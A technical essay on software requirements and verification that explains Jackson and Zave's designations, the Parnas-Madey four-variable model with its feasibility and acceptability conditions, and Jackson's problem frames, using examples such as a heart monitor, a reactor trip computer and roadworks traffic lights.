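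McCarthy also arrived at something close to the split between S and R. His example is a program that clears aircraft to land. A specification can relate the program's inputs to its outputs, and whether the program meets it is then purely a mathematical question. A specification can also require that the aircraft land safely, which depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience, the condition of the aircraft and the absence of traffic not using the system. McCarthy thought one could prove safe landing only within a mathematical theory of all these matters. Verification would then be a branch of applied mathematics, with the same philosophical problems as the other branches.

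Fetzer later said that he had always accepted verification as applied mathematics. In a newsgroup post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), he rejected the thesis that a proof of correctness conclusively guarantees performance, but accepted that it gives relative evidence and is one method among several for assessing software. Charlie Martin, a practitioner of formal methods who had been arguing with him, replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it". So the two sides had little left to dispute about logic. Martin added that formal methods usually give little insight into whether a specification is the right one, a point that Fetzer's distinction does not cover.

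The gap also matters more for some models than for others. Barwise trusted mathematical models of computers more than most models in applied mathematics, because people build computers and know how they work. He was much less confident about models of the surroundings, which may have to include what users believe, want and can physically do. He thought many so-called software bugs are really situations or uses that the builders did not anticipate. Verifying that a program computes the intended algorithm begs "at least half the question" if nobody has checked that the algorithm suits its surroundings.

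### What testing adds

Recent experience with verified software supports Barwise on the platform side. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked his colleague Gerwin Klein what was left to test in seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof covering all its functions. The developers test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it does not cover, and timing. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended, and they test the kernel together with other software. Paulson adds that the bugs researchers found in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, were in its unverified parts. He concludes that people do not find bugs in verified code. Two projects are a small sample, and both produced software that interacts mainly with other software.

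Smith observed that a simulation checks a program against a model of the world, so it cannot reveal that the model is wrong. For example, a simulated hospital ward that assumes silence whenever a patient's heart stops will not test the program against the noise of a ventilator. Smith also wrote that people usually come to trust a program because it has worked reliably for some time where they use it, and that they expect some failures along the way. The American missile defence system planned in the 1980s was expected to need at least ten million lines of code, and nobody could have tested it in real use without a nuclear attack.

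## Tying formal terms to observable things

Nobody can check whether "a stopped heart is quiet" is true of a ward without first being able to tell a stopped heart from a beating one. The symbols in a formula give no help with this. Jackson's remedy is the *designation*, a recognition rule like those he and Zave wrote for the turnstile's five events. He takes the idea from *Domain descriptions*, by Jackson and Zave (1993). One of Jackson's examples is

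Mother(x, y) ≈ x is the genetic mother of y

The left side is the formal term and the right side is the recognition rule. Jackson reached this wording in steps. "x is the mother of y" doesn't make clear whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count, and "the natural mother" fails in cases of surrogacy. He expected that even "genetic" might become ambiguous if genetic engineers learned to combine the inheritance of several mothers in one child. Mitochondrial donation, in which a child gets a small part of its DNA from a second woman, has since made that a practical question.

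In logic, an interpretation assigns meanings to the symbols of a formula. Van Lamsweerde points out that a designation is an interpretation whose objects must be in the problem world.

Many everyday nouns make poor designated terms. In airline software, for example, "flight" is ambiguous because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one. Jackson instead designates planes, take-offs and landings, because an observer can recognise these reliably. He then defines a "trip" as a take-off together with the same plane's next landing.

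### Designations, definitions and assertions

The trip shows the second way to introduce a word. A *definition* builds a new term from terms that already have a meaning, and anyone can replace the new term with the longer expression it abbreviates. An *assertion* says something about the world that observation could refute. Jackson's warehouse example, slightly simplified, contains all three:

| Kind of statement | Example | What can be wrong with it |
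|---|---|---|
| Designation | Stock(t) ≈ the number of widgets in the warehouse at time t | The rule may be vague, for instance about broken widgets |
| Definition | ExpectedStock(t) = all widgets received before t, less all widgets issued before t | The name may mislead |
| Assertion | Stock(t) and ExpectedStock(t) are always equal | It may be false |

Suppose the warehouse has received 100 widgets and issued 60, and a thief has taken 35. The expected stock is 40, but a clerk counts only 5 on the shelves. The count disproves the assertion that the expected stock equals the number of widgets on the shelves. It does not affect the definition of expected stock as widgets received minus widgets issued, which still gives 40.

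Suppose that an analyst writes only one sentence: "The stock is the number of widgets received less the number issued." A programmer can reasonably read this as the definition of "stock". The program then reports a stock of 40 and accepts an order for 20, which the warehouse cannot fill. Under that definition, the program still meets the requirement that the company accept only orders covered by its stock. The analyst has assumed that nobody steals widgets, but the assumption appears nowhere in W, so nobody thinks to question it. Anderson (2000), in lecture slides on software descriptions, lists another kind of description, the rough sketch, a tentative account of something people are still exploring. The analyst's sentence would do no harm as a rough sketch if somebody later sorted it into its parts.

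Formal notation does not by itself distinguish definitions from assertions about the world. Jackson shows two short descriptions that have the same form in Z, a specification language based on set theory. One defines the lent books as those for which the library has a borrower. The other asserts that the enrolled children in a school are those with a desk. An enrolled child without a desk would refute this assertion.

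Whether observation can refute a sentence also depends on how its terms were introduced. A lecture slide from the University of Washington's *Using designations* gives the statement that a human mother is female and has human children. Observation could refute either part if "mother" has its own designation, but if an analyst had defined a mother as a female parent, the first part would be true by definition.

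In Jackson's example, the confusion had serious consequences. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the position of the valve. Jackson blames the lack of a clear designation for "shut". A written designation would have helped only if somebody had compared it with the wiring, but it would have made it easy to state the missing assumption that the valve is shut whenever the current is in the state the indicator shows as "shut".

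Without designations, readers also lose the ability to object. They guess what a term means from its everyday use. When a sentence seems false, they assume they guessed wrong and change their interpretation instead of correcting the document. According to Jackson, this continues until they find an outright contradiction or can no longer believe their interpretation.

A definition can depend on an assertion. Jackson and Zave name two states of their turnstile, one in which the next event is a push and one in which it is an entry. These names make sense only if pushes and entries alternate, so Jackson and Zave put the definition and the assertion in the same description, which two pushes in a row would refute. For the lock signals, they define states that cover every possible sequence, so no observation could refute that description. They state separately that nobody can push before the first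 unlock, a claim that one early push would refute.

### How a small vocabulary fixes the scope

Every term in the turnstile's requirement either names one of the five designated events or is defined from them. The developers can define "credit" as coins minus pushes, but they can't define "profit", because none of the five events involves wages or animal feed. The requirement therefore excludes arguments about whether the zoo should sell its land. Someone who wanted to include them would have to designate new phenomena, which the others would notice.

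A short list of designations also leaves fewer places for error. Jackson calls a well-chosen set a "narrow bridge" between the world and its description. The rule for each designation has some margin of doubt, and he argues that a claim about the finished system cannot be more accurate than the rules it depends on.

The five rules leave out other cases besides the visitor who climbs over the barrier. A father who walks through with a child on his shoulders makes one entry, but two people are now inside.

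Terms for time need designations too. Jackson and Zave treat events as instantaneous and strictly ordered. A coin may drop while a hand is moving the barrier, but the description must put one event before the other. The rule for a push helps by placing it at the moment when the barrier reaches its intermediate position.

### When has a heart stopped?

The hospital's requirement for the patient monitor begins with the words "if the patient's heart stops". A first attempt at a designation only repeats them:

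Stopped(p, t) ≈ at time t, patient p's heart has stopped

Hearts rest between beats. Read literally, this rule says that a healthy heart stops about once a second, and the hospital has asked for a warning each time. The analyst therefore adds a duration:

Stopped(p, t) ≈ patient p's heart has not beaten in the ten seconds before t

This raises the question of what a beat is. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart muscle quivers without pumping blood, and an electrocardiogram shows plenty of activity. In pulseless electrical activity, the trace can look almost normal although the patient has no pulse. If a beat is an electrical event, neither heart has stopped and the requirement does not call for a nurse. The hospital certainly wants one to come, so the rule should be about blood:

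Stopped(p, t) ≈ patient p's heart has pumped no blood in the ten seconds before t

A heart that squeezes out a few drops has not stopped according to this rule, but the patient is dying all the same. Nor can anyone on the ward see blood leaving the heart. The next version gives the observer something to do:

Stopped(p, t) ≈ a trained nurse feeling patient p's neck throughout the ten seconds before t would find no pulse

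A hospital can define a stopped heart as one that gives no pulse a nurse can feel for ten seconds, but some cases remain hard. Two nurses may disagree about a faint pulse. Some patients with an implanted pump have no pulse that a nurse can feel, although their blood circulates well. A heart that beats once every nine seconds never counts as stopped, although the patient is in grave danger. The hospital would do better to write a separate requirement for slow hearts than to stretch the word "stopped" to include them. The ten-second limit is also a choice, since nothing in particular happens to the body at that point.

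Jackson allows a rule to have hard cases as long as it is good enough for the world in which the system will operate, for as long as it operates. "b is a bird" may be a good rule for a children's zoo but useless for a study of evolution. Similarly, a ward that never admits patients with implanted pumps can ignore them, provided that someone records in W that they are never admitted.

Repairing the rule also changes the meaning of W. If "stopped" meant "silent", the assumption that a stopped heart is quiet would be true by definition. Under the pulse rule, it is an empirical claim, and a doubtful one, because a heart that contracts too weakly to produce a pulse may still close its valves audibly. That sound could keep the buzzer off, just as a noisy ventilator would.

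"Sound level" also needs a rule. If it means the sound at a single instant, it drops below the threshold between heartbeats, so the assumption that a beating heart keeps it above the threshold is false for every patient. It has to mean something like the loudest sound in the past ten seconds.

### Why every formal description is approximate

Jackson holds that there will always be more hard cases like these, because the physical world is not a formal system. In his 1997 paper, he explains that any general statement about the world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, because an unlimited number of considerations may bear on it. In *Formalism and Informality in Software Development* (2002), he calls formalising an informal reality a fundamental and somewhat neglected part of the work.

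Like Barwise, Jackson makes an exception for computers, because people build them. A keyboard's circuitry provides an objective test of whether someone hit a key, whereas people may argue about whether one car hit another. Jackson therefore sees no basic difficulty in demanding a formal specification, which mentions only shared phenomena. The difficulty lies in R and W. *What can we expect from program verification?* (Jackson, 2006) adds that specifications derived from a requirement inherit its incompleteness, and that engineers often improve a requirement only by building a version and trying it out, as they have done with motor vehicles for more than 120 years.

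Ladkin's oranges seem to be a counterexample to Jackson's claim, since "there are five oranges in the bowl" can be exactly true. The claim still holds if it is about the rule for applying a term and not about each use of that rule. The rule works for a bowl of five ordinary oranges, but another bowl might hold half an orange or a tangerine. So a formal statement can be exactly right today without any guarantee that it will be clear tomorrow what its terms apply to.

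Even so, Jackson did not give up formal description. In the mailing-list post *Static Analysis*, Jackson (2014) agreed that formalising something raises questions that people might otherwise neglect. The heart example supports this, because the question about fibrillation arose only when the analyst had to say what a beat was.

### When nobody can write the rule

Suppose a car uses a camera to brake automatically for pedestrians. An analyst can write a designation for the people outside the car, such as "x is a person on foot on or beside the road". The analyst can then settle the hard cases, including wheelchair users and someone pushing a bicycle, one at a time, as Jackson did with mothers.

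The camera, however, gives the machine only a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The monitor's designers could link a stopped heart to a threshold on one number. Nobody can write down which grids of numbers show a pedestrian, because the same person produces very different numbers in a different coat or in the rain. Developers therefore collect images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and train a program to reproduce the marks as closely as it can. For the machine, the marked images replace the designation, since they are its only source for what "pedestrian" means.

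The word now covers three different things, much as "stock" covered two:

| Term | Recognition rule |
|---|---|
| Present(i) | A pedestrian was in the camera's field of view when it took image i |
| Marked(i) | The annotators marked a pedestrian in image i |
| Detected(i) | The program reports a pedestrian in image i |

The car's passengers and the people on the road care about Present. The program learns from Marked, and developers usually score it by comparing Detected with Marked on images held out of training. They are assuming that Marked agrees with Present in the world, and a high score is no evidence for that. If a man in dark clothes is invisible in a night photograph, the annotators mark nobody, the program reports nobody, and the comparison counts this as a success. A team that uses "pedestrian" for all three terms hides this assumption, as the analyst did by writing one sentence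 about stock.

A set of examples is also much harder to criticise than a rule. A reader can object that the phrase "the natural mother" doesn't settle cases of surrogacy. Someone looking through 100,000 marked photographs may see hundreds without finding out whether a shop-window dummy counts, or noticing that none of the photographs shows a person in a wheelchair. The examples also give no answer for an image outside the collection. The trained program does, but its rule is a very large set of numbers that nobody can read as a sentence about people on foot. Written instructions to the annotators partly help, because a critic can examine them, but they guide the annotators and not the program.

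Annotators also disagree. Suppose two of them mark the same 100 images and differ on 6. If each image has a right answer, at least one annotator is wrong on each of those 6, so one of them has made at least three mistakes. By Jackson's argument about the accuracy of rules, comparing the program's output with either person's marks could not support a claim that the program errs only once in a thousand images.

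Developers often settle such differences by majority vote, which produces a single answer but discards the reason for the dispute. Some annotators disagree because the picture is too dark, and a second camera or a record of who was on the road could show who was right. Others see the picture clearly but disagree about whether a woman wheeling a bicycle is a pedestrian. Developers need a better rule to settle that disagreement, because more votes will only show which reading is more popular.

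In the pedestrian example, someone standing at the roadside could check the marks, but a term such as "offensive message" may have no equivalent of Present. If five people read a message and three call it offensive, there may be no further fact that the other two missed. A company could designate something more observable, such as "the recipient complained", but that is a different requirement, and it doesn't cover recipients who are offended and say nothing.

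## Sensors, actuators and the four-variable model

A computer has no direct access to the pressure in a nuclear reactor. A sensor turns the pressure into a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into a number, and the program works with the number. To shut the reactor down, the program writes another number, which other devices turn into a physical action. All these devices introduce errors, but the division into world and machine has no separate category for them. David Parnas, who co-wrote the A-7 requirements document, developed a model with Jan Madey that does. *Functional documents for computer systems* (Parnas and Madey, 1995) uses this model to define what the documents for a computer system should contain.

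### Four quantities and five relations

The model takes its name from four kinds of quantity:

- *Monitored quantities* (m) are quantities in the world that the users want the system to measure, such as the pressure.
- *Controlled quantities* (c) are quantities in the world that the system is meant to influence, such as whether the reactor is running.
- *Inputs* (i) are the values in the computer's input registers.
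- *Outputs* (o) are the values in its output registers.

Monitored and controlled quantities need not be physical. Parnas and Madey also mention the number of people assigned to a task and the wishes of a user.

Each letter stands for a function of time. Since m gives the pressure at every moment, a statement about m and c can require a shutdown within two seconds of a rise in pressure. Control engineers had long described systems this way, and Parnas and Madey thought anyone who proposed a new logic for timing should explain why the existing method was inadequate.

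Five relations, each a set of pairs, connect the quantities. For example, the pair (m, c) belongs to NAT (short for "nature") if the controlled quantities can behave as c describes while the monitored quantities behave as m describes.

| Relation | Connects | What it describes | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | m and c | What physical laws and existing equipment allow | Domain experts and control engineers |
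| REQ | m and c | What the system should bring about | Domain experts and control engineers |
| IN | m and i | Which readings the input devices can give | System designers |
| OUT | o and c | Which effects the output devices can have | System designers |
| SOF | i and o | How the program responds to its inputs | Software engineers |

IN usually pairs one pressure with several possible readings, because no sensor is exact. REQ usually allows several responses to one pressure, because users can tolerate small errors. If NAT excludes some behaviour of the monitored quantities, the designers may assume that behaviour never occurs.

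### A converter that defeats every program

Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum (2015), in *Implementability of requirements in the four-variable model*, show why REQ needs those tolerances. Their example is an 8-bit converter for voltages between 0 and 5 volts. It divides the range into 256 steps and outputs the number of the step:

i = ⌊m × 256 / 5⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose that the converter can also be wrong by up to 0.02 volts in either direction, which is slightly more than one step.

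| Actual voltage | Reading from a perfect converter | Possible readings with the error | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.47 | 126 | 125, 126, 127 | c1 |
| 2.49 | 127 | 126, 127, 128 | c2 |
| 2.51 | 128 | 127, 128, 129 | c3 |

If the program receives 127, the voltage could be any of the three. The correct result is different for each, so any result the program produces will be wrong for two of them. No program can fix this, because the converter loses the necessary information before the program runs. The engineers can buy a more accurate converter or relax the requirement, for instance by also accepting c2 at 2.47 and 2.51 volts.

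Some tolerance is necessary even without the error. A perfect 8-bit converter gives 127 for every voltage from about 2.48 up to 2.5, so no program could meet a requirement that demanded different results for voltages in that range.

Engineers may still have good reason to write the exact version first. In *Applying the SCR Requirements Method to the Light Control Case Study* (2000), Constance Heitmeyer and Ramesh Bharadwaj use the Software Cost Reduction (SCR) method, which grew out of the A-7 work and records REQ in tables. They begin with the ideal behaviour, as if the system could measure and compute perfectly, and add time limits and possibly tolerances later. This keeps the first version simple, but a team that stops there may have a requirement that no system can meet.

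### Conditions that an impossible system can pass

Parnas and Madey gave two conditions for checking the five relations. The requirements are *feasible* if, for every behaviour of the monitored quantities that NAT allows, there is at least one response that both REQ and NAT allow. The software is *acceptable* if, for all m, i, o and c,

IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c)

In other words, whenever the devices, the program and nature all behave as described, the result is one that REQ allows.

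Gunter and colleagues found a case that passes both conditions although no such system can exist. Under NAT, m is always negative and c is always positive. IN, SOF and OUT each copy their value unchanged, so c must equal m. But then c would have to be both positive and negative, so the left side of the implication is never true, and the software is vacuously acceptable for any feasible requirement.

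Patcas and colleagues describe a more practical failure. Their program doubles the reading from the 8-bit converter and stores the result in an 8-bit variable, which can hold numbers up to 255. Under NAT, the voltage never exceeds 2.49 volts, so a perfect converter would give a reading of at most 127, which doubles to 254 and fits. But with the error of 0.02 volts, the reading can be 128, which doubles to 256 and does not fit. The program then crashes or produces a wrong value. If it crashes, there is no output for that reading, so the acceptability formula does not rule out the crash. Parnas and Madey partly guard against this by defining SOF to cover every possible input, but the formula does not enforce this.

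Patcas and colleagues call the original conditions "angelic", because they work as intended only if designers and devices happen to make the right choice wherever there is more than one. Their "demonic" replacements have to hold whichever choice is made:

- *Feasibility*: for every m that NAT allows, REQ must allow at least one response, and NAT must allow every response that REQ allows.
- *Acceptability*: for every m that REQ covers, the devices and the program must always produce a result, whichever reading the sensor gives, and REQ must allow every result they can produce.

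The new feasibility condition has the same form as relative consistency, with REQ in place of S. It excludes an autopilot requirement that permits climb rates the aircraft cannot reach, even if the requirement also permits slower ones. Engineers can usually repair such a requirement by deleting the responses that NAT rules out.

Both examples now fail. In Gunter and colleagues' example, when m is −3, feasibility limits REQ to positive values of c, but the system can produce only −3. The doubling program fails because a reading of 128 leads to no result that REQ allows.

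### Testing whether acceptable software exists

The same approach lets engineers find out, before anyone writes a program, whether an acceptable one is possible. Patcas and colleagues prove that, for feasible requirements, one exists exactly when two things are true. The input devices must give a reading for every m that REQ covers. And for every reading i there must be an output o, one to which the output devices respond, such that for all m and c,

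IN(m, i) ∧ OUT(o, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c)

The output must therefore be right for every state of the world that could have produced the reading, and for every effect the output devices could have. The converter fails this test when the reading is 127.

The least restrictive specification of the software allows every output that passes for each reading. In the four-variable model, engineers can in principle calculate S from REQ, NAT, IN and OUT, whereas Jackson and Zave reached their turnstile specification through a series of judgements.

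Patcas and colleagues apply the test to a pressure trip computer in a reactor's shutdown system. The computer must trip, meaning shut the reactor down, at pressures of 2450 units or more, and must not trip at 2400 or less. Between these values it must keep its previous output, so that small fluctuations in the sensor signal don't switch it back and forth. The converter drops the fraction and may then be wrong by up to 5 units.

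Suppose the computer has not tripped and the reading is 2445. The pressure could be anywhere from 2440 to just under 2451. If the pressure is 2445, the computer must not trip, but if it is 2450.5, the computer must trip. No output is right in both cases, so no acceptable program exists. The same conflict occurs at every reading from 2445 to 2454 and, if the computer has already tripped, at every reading from 2395 to 2405.

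The engineers could relax the requirement near 2450 in several ways:

| Pressures at which the computer may trip or wait | Program trips when the reading reaches | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2440 to 2450 | 2445 | Up to 10 units early, never late |
| 2445 to 2455 | 2450 | Up to 5 units early or late |
| 2450 to 2460 | 2455 | Never early, up to 10 units late |

Patcas and colleagues list the top and bottom options and a wider one that combines them, and they work out the bottom one in detail. The middle option is not on their list, but it also passes the test. A programmer would get it by copying the number 2450 from the requirement into the program.

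The test gives no reason to prefer one option over another, but the consequences differ. With the bottom option, the pressure may reach almost 2460 before a shutdown is certain, while with the top option, the computer may shut down a reactor that is working normally. Patcas and colleagues say domain experts and the client would have to approve the relaxed requirement. They checked their results with the proof assistant Coq, but found the tolerances by hand.

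Tolerances also make it harder to divide up the work. Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum prove in *A Separation Principle for Embedded System Interfacing* that if all the relations are exact functions, one team can choose the sensors and another the actuators, and acceptable software will exist as long as each choice is adequate by itself. With tolerances, this is not always true. For example, suppose a heater's sensor cannot distinguish a cool room from a cold one, and the requirement accepts low or medium heat in a cool room and medium or high heat in a cold one. The sensor is adequate by itself because medium heat would always be right. An actuator with only low and high settings is also adequate by itself because each room has a setting that suits it. Together they fail because neither setting is right for both rooms.

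### What has no symbol in the model

In Jackson and Zave's terms, if the machine is the computer and its program, the inputs and outputs are the shared phenomena, REQ corresponds to R, and NAT, IN and OUT together make up W. The acceptability formula is the satisfaction argument, with W divided into three parts that each have a responsible author. If the machine also includes the sensors and actuators, the boundary is at m and c, and REQ is S.

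The relations mention only these four kinds of quantity, so the model has no symbol for anything in the world that the system neither monitors nor controls. Parnas and Madey recommend writing documents in terms of the quantities that users care about, even when the system measures something related to them. For the patient monitor, m can therefore be the heartbeat, and IN can contain the assumption that a stopped heart gives a low reading. But the system neither monitors nor controls a noisy ventilator nearby. An engineer who thinks of the ventilator can only widen IN so that a stopped heart may also give a high reading. If the hospital wants the buzzer to sound for stopped hearts and stay silent for beating ones, the test then correctly shows that no acceptable program exists. The engineer still cannot state in the model the useful assumption that no ventilator is near the bed, which a nurse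 could check.

In the trip computer example, the model leaves out even part of the reactor. The variable "pressure" stands for the voltage from the pressure sensor, and IN describes only the converter. If the sensor drifted so that its voltage corresponded to 2400 units when the reactor was at 2500, every formula in the model would still be true.

Even the original feasibility condition wrongly rejects the zoo turnstile, as relative consistency does, because the turnstile's lock is meant to prevent some of the events that the system monitors.

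If a device breaks, IN or OUT becomes false, and the acceptability formula no longer constrains the program. Parnas and Madey suggest adding "fail-soft" versions of the formula, in which a weaker IN or OUT describes the broken device and a weaker REQ describes what the system should still do. The program has to satisfy all the versions at once, which may be impossible. Suppose a disconnected sensor always reads 0, and the engineers want the trip computer to trip when this happens. The normal requirement forbids tripping at low pressures, but a working sensor can also read 0 at some of them. The program can satisfy both versions only if NAT rules out those pressures.

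### Adding the plant and the operator

Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, extend the model to eight variables. DesCert was a project of the research institute SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington to produce evidence for certifying safety-critical software. It adds these four variables:

- *Environment*: outside conditions, such as wind or terrain.
- *Pose*: the state of the plant, which is the vehicle, building or other physical thing under control. It includes position and temperature.
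- *Command*: what the operator tells the system to do.
- *Display*: what the system shows the operator.

The main claim about a system is again an implication. If the models of the world, the plant and the operator hold, the sensor and actuator errors stay within their limits, and the controller meets its specification, then the requirement holds. The requirement is stated only in terms of the four new variables. Monitored and controlled quantities now appear only in the intermediate steps of the argument, much as pushes did for the turnstile.

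Shankar and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat that should keep a room between two temperatures, Low and High. It turns the heater on when the reading falls below Low + Δ, where Δ is a safety margin. Suppose that the thermometer may read up to ε degrees too high, that the room cools by at most ρ degrees per second, and that the heater responds within τ seconds. The room may then be as cold as Low + Δ − ε − ρτ before the heater comes on, so the margin must satisfy

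Δ ≥ ε + ρτ

(Shankar and colleagues print this inequality reversed, evidently by mistake.) The error ε comes from the premise about the sensor, the cooling rate ρ from the premise about the plant, and the delay τ from the premise about the timing of the computer and its messages. In their example, τ adds up to about 0.7 seconds. If someone leaves a window open on a winter night, the room may cool faster than ρ, and an engineer can then see that the premise about the plant is false. The requirement also needs an exception for a room that is too hot when the thermostat is switched on, since a heater cannot cool it.

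The project's first phase concentrated on the controller specification, so the full implication is mainly a plan for an argument. Like Parnas and Madey's acceptability formula, the implication can also hold vacuously if the models of the world, plant and operator contradict one another.

### From the A-7 to Darlington

The model came from practice. Parnas and Madey date the first use of an early version to 1977, during work on the 523-page A-7 requirements document. Ontario Hydro, a Canadian electricity company, later used the approach to verify the shutdown software of its Darlington nuclear power station, and engineers used it again when redesigning that software in the 1990s. In 1994, Lockheed applied SCR to the C-130J transport aircraft's flight program, which has more than 250,000 lines of code. Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj call this the largest application of the method up to 2000.

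Parnas and Madey considered the early projects successful, though they found the documents "useful but very time consuming". Writing the documents took as much care as programming or mathematics, and Parnas and Madey did not expect the method to be fully practical until tools took over the most tedious work. Wassyng and Lawford spent thirteen years helping to develop the Darlington shutdown systems. In *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, they report that they had to modify academic processes and notations to make them acceptable to industry.

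By 2000, the NRL had tools that could automatically check SCR tables for type errors, missing cases and contradictory instructions. Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj report that engineers at Rockwell used them to find 28 errors, many of them serious, in the requirements for a flight guidance system. In two other projects, specifying and analysing a moderately complex system took only one person-month. These figures come from the tools' developers and do not include the work of finding out how the equipment behaves. A consistency checker can find a pressure for which a table gives no response, but engineers have to measure the converter to learn whether its error is at most 5 units.

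## Splitting a problem by the parts of its environment

The four-variable model divides every system in the same way, so it has no separate element for the ventilator beside the patient's bed. In the *problem diagrams* that Michael Jackson set out in his 2001 book *Problem Frames*, the analyst decides which parts of the world to distinguish and can give the ventilator its own box.

### Reading a problem diagram

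Each part of the world is a *domain* and has its own box. The machine's box has a double stripe. A solid line joins two boxes that share phenomena, and its label gives the phenomena and, before an exclamation mark, the domain that controls them. The patient monitor's diagram would have five solid lines:

| Line | Shared phenomenon | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient to sensor | Sound of the heart | Patient |
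| Ventilator to sensor | Noise | Ventilator |
| Sensor to machine | Sound level | Sensor |
| Machine to buzzer | Buzzer signal | Machine |
| Buzzer to nurse | Sound of the buzzer | Buzzer |

The requirement goes in a dashed oval. A plain dashed line connects it to each domain it only refers to, here the patient. A dashed arrow connects it to each domain it constrains, meaning that the machine has to bring something about there. Here that is the nurse, who must receive the warning.

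The distinction matters in the lift example from *Problems, Solutions and Requirements* (Jackson, 2008), where a lobby display shows which floor the car is on. If the requirement were only that the display and the car agree, a machine could satisfy it by moving the car to whatever floor the display showed. The display requirement should therefore constrain the display and only refer to the car.

A diagram does not help with a domain that the analyst leaves out. Van Lamsweerde's diagram of an automatic handbrake shows a controller, a car and a driver. The controller releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. But an engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. Jackson describes a test driver who stopped at the factory gates, set such a brake with a button and got out to open the gates. The brake released and the car moved. Jackson's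 slides do not give the cause, but the air conditioner would explain it.

### Three kinds of domain

Jackson classifies domains by what an analyst can reasonably assume about them:

- A *causal* domain has predictable relationships between its phenomena, like a lamp that lights when it receives current. W can state these relationships as laws, although Jackson (2005), in *Problem frames and software engineering*, warns that such a domain follows them with high but never perfect reliability.
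- A *biddable* domain usually consists of people. The designers can ask them to do something but cannot make them do it, so assumptions about what they will do are expectations.
- A *lexical* domain consists of data, such as a document or a database. The analyst can assume that a value stays as it is until someone or something changes it.

How a domain is classified depends on the problem. A car and its driver are biddable when the question is whether they will stop at a red light, but causal when it is how far they travel after the driver brakes. Jackson's claim that lexical domains raise no concerns about reliability holds for a document when someone is writing an editor, but not for a hospital's treatment log when the disk may be full. An analyst who worries about the disk has to describe the log as a causal domain.

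### Five basic frames

A *problem frame* is a template for a class of simple problems. It consists of a diagram with the kinds of domain marked on it and an outline of the satisfaction argument. Cox, Hall and Rapanotti (2005), in *A roadmap of problem frames research*, list five basic frames from Jackson's book:

| Frame | Example | What the argument must show |
|---|---|---|
| Required behaviour | Traffic lights that follow a fixed regime | Given how the controlled domain responds to the machine's signals, it behaves as required |
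| Commanded behaviour | A sluice gate that an operator raises and lowers | The domain does what the operator commands, and the machine refuses commands that make no sense or would do damage |
| Information display | The lobby display of a lift | The sensors' signals reflect the state of the world, and the display responds to the machine's commands, so that it matches the world |
| Simple workpieces | A text editor | Each sensible command makes the right change to the document, and other commands do no harm |
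| Transformation | Payslips produced from timesheets | The machine reads all of the input, and its output corresponds to the input according to the stated rules |

In the first three frames, the argument depends on facts about physical equipment. In the last two, it depends mostly on how the data are structured, so less in W could turn out to be false.

Jackson also asks whether some sequence of signals could damage a device, what state the world is in when the machine starts, and whether the machine has information when it needs it. The outline covers none of these questions. Jackson and Zave dealt with the first for the turnstile by requiring the machine to alternate its lock signals. The third arises with a lift's lobby display, which has to show requests that passengers made earlier. The usual solution is to add a lexical domain, a stored model of the lift and its users. One subproblem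 keeps the model in agreement with the lift, and another keeps the display in agreement with the model.

### Traffic lights at roadworks

The roadworks light is a required behaviour problem. Its diagram is a chain from the control unit to the light unit to the cars. The requirement constrains the cars so that a northbound and a southbound car are never on the single-lane stretch together. In the version Seater and Jackson checked, W included the assumption that no car is on the stretch unless the green lamp for its direction is on. This is false whenever the lights change while a car is still on the stretch, even if every driver obeys them. They knew this but, for simplicity, left out the delay while cars clear the stretch.

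If the stretch is 200 metres long and every car travels at 5 metres per second or more, a car takes at most 40 seconds to drive through it, which the designer rounds up to 45. Separating the drivers from their cars helps because different things can go wrong with each.

| Domain | Kind | Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light unit | Causal | All lamps are off when the control unit starts, and each pulse switches one lamp on or off | A bulb fails, or the control unit restarts while a lamp is on |
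| Drivers | Biddable | Nobody enters the stretch when the lamps for their direction show only red | A driver jumps the light, or a resident pulls out of a driveway halfway along |
| Cars | Causal | Every car leaves less than 45 seconds after entering | A car breaks down, or a tractor at 4 metres per second takes 50 seconds |

Under the specification, the control unit starts by switching on both red lamps, and from then on it keeps exactly one lamp on in each direction. It changes a direction to green only if the other direction has shown red for at least the last 45 seconds.

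For the satisfaction argument, suppose two cars met on the stretch and the southbound one entered second. The northbound car was still there, so it had entered less than 45 seconds earlier. The southbound driver entered on green, and the control unit shows green in one direction only when the other direction has been red for at least the previous 45 seconds. So the northbound driver entered on red, which contradicts the assumption about drivers. The same reasoning works with the directions swapped.

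The argument covers only cars that enter after the lights come on. Two cars may already be facing each other on the stretch when a worker switches on the unit, so somebody has to clear the road first.

To allow for the tractor, the designer has to weaken the assumption about cars and make the machine wait longer, which lengthens the queues. No waiting time is long enough for a car that has broken down, because the control unit cannot detect cars. Detecting them would require a sensor on the road, which adds a new domain to the diagram and new assumptions about it.

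### Moving the requirement towards the machine

In *Requirement Progression in Problem Frames*, Seater, Daniel Jackson and Gheyi show the procedure from the traffic light example as moves on the diagram. The analyst starts at the domain that the requirement constrains, rephrases the requirement, and attaches each new assumption, called a *breadcrumb*, to the domain it describes. Once the rephrased requirement mentions only phenomena that this domain shares with its neighbour on the machine's side, the analyst moves the requirement to that neighbour.

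Once the requirement has been moved to the machine, the breadcrumbs are the part of W that the argument uses. Michael Jackson's book had sketched a similar idea, *problem progression*, which deletes a domain from the diagram at each step. Seater and colleagues keep every domain, so a reviewer can see the whole argument in the final diagram. They also insist that each breadcrumb concern a single domain, so that one expert can judge it. For example, a traffic engineer can say how drivers respond to a red light without knowing how the lights are wired.

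The researchers developed the method while working with the Burr Proton Therapy Center in Boston, which treats patients with radiation. They needed facts about a very complex system, but the engineers did not have time to describe all of it. By working back from a requirement, the researchers could tell which facts to ask for.

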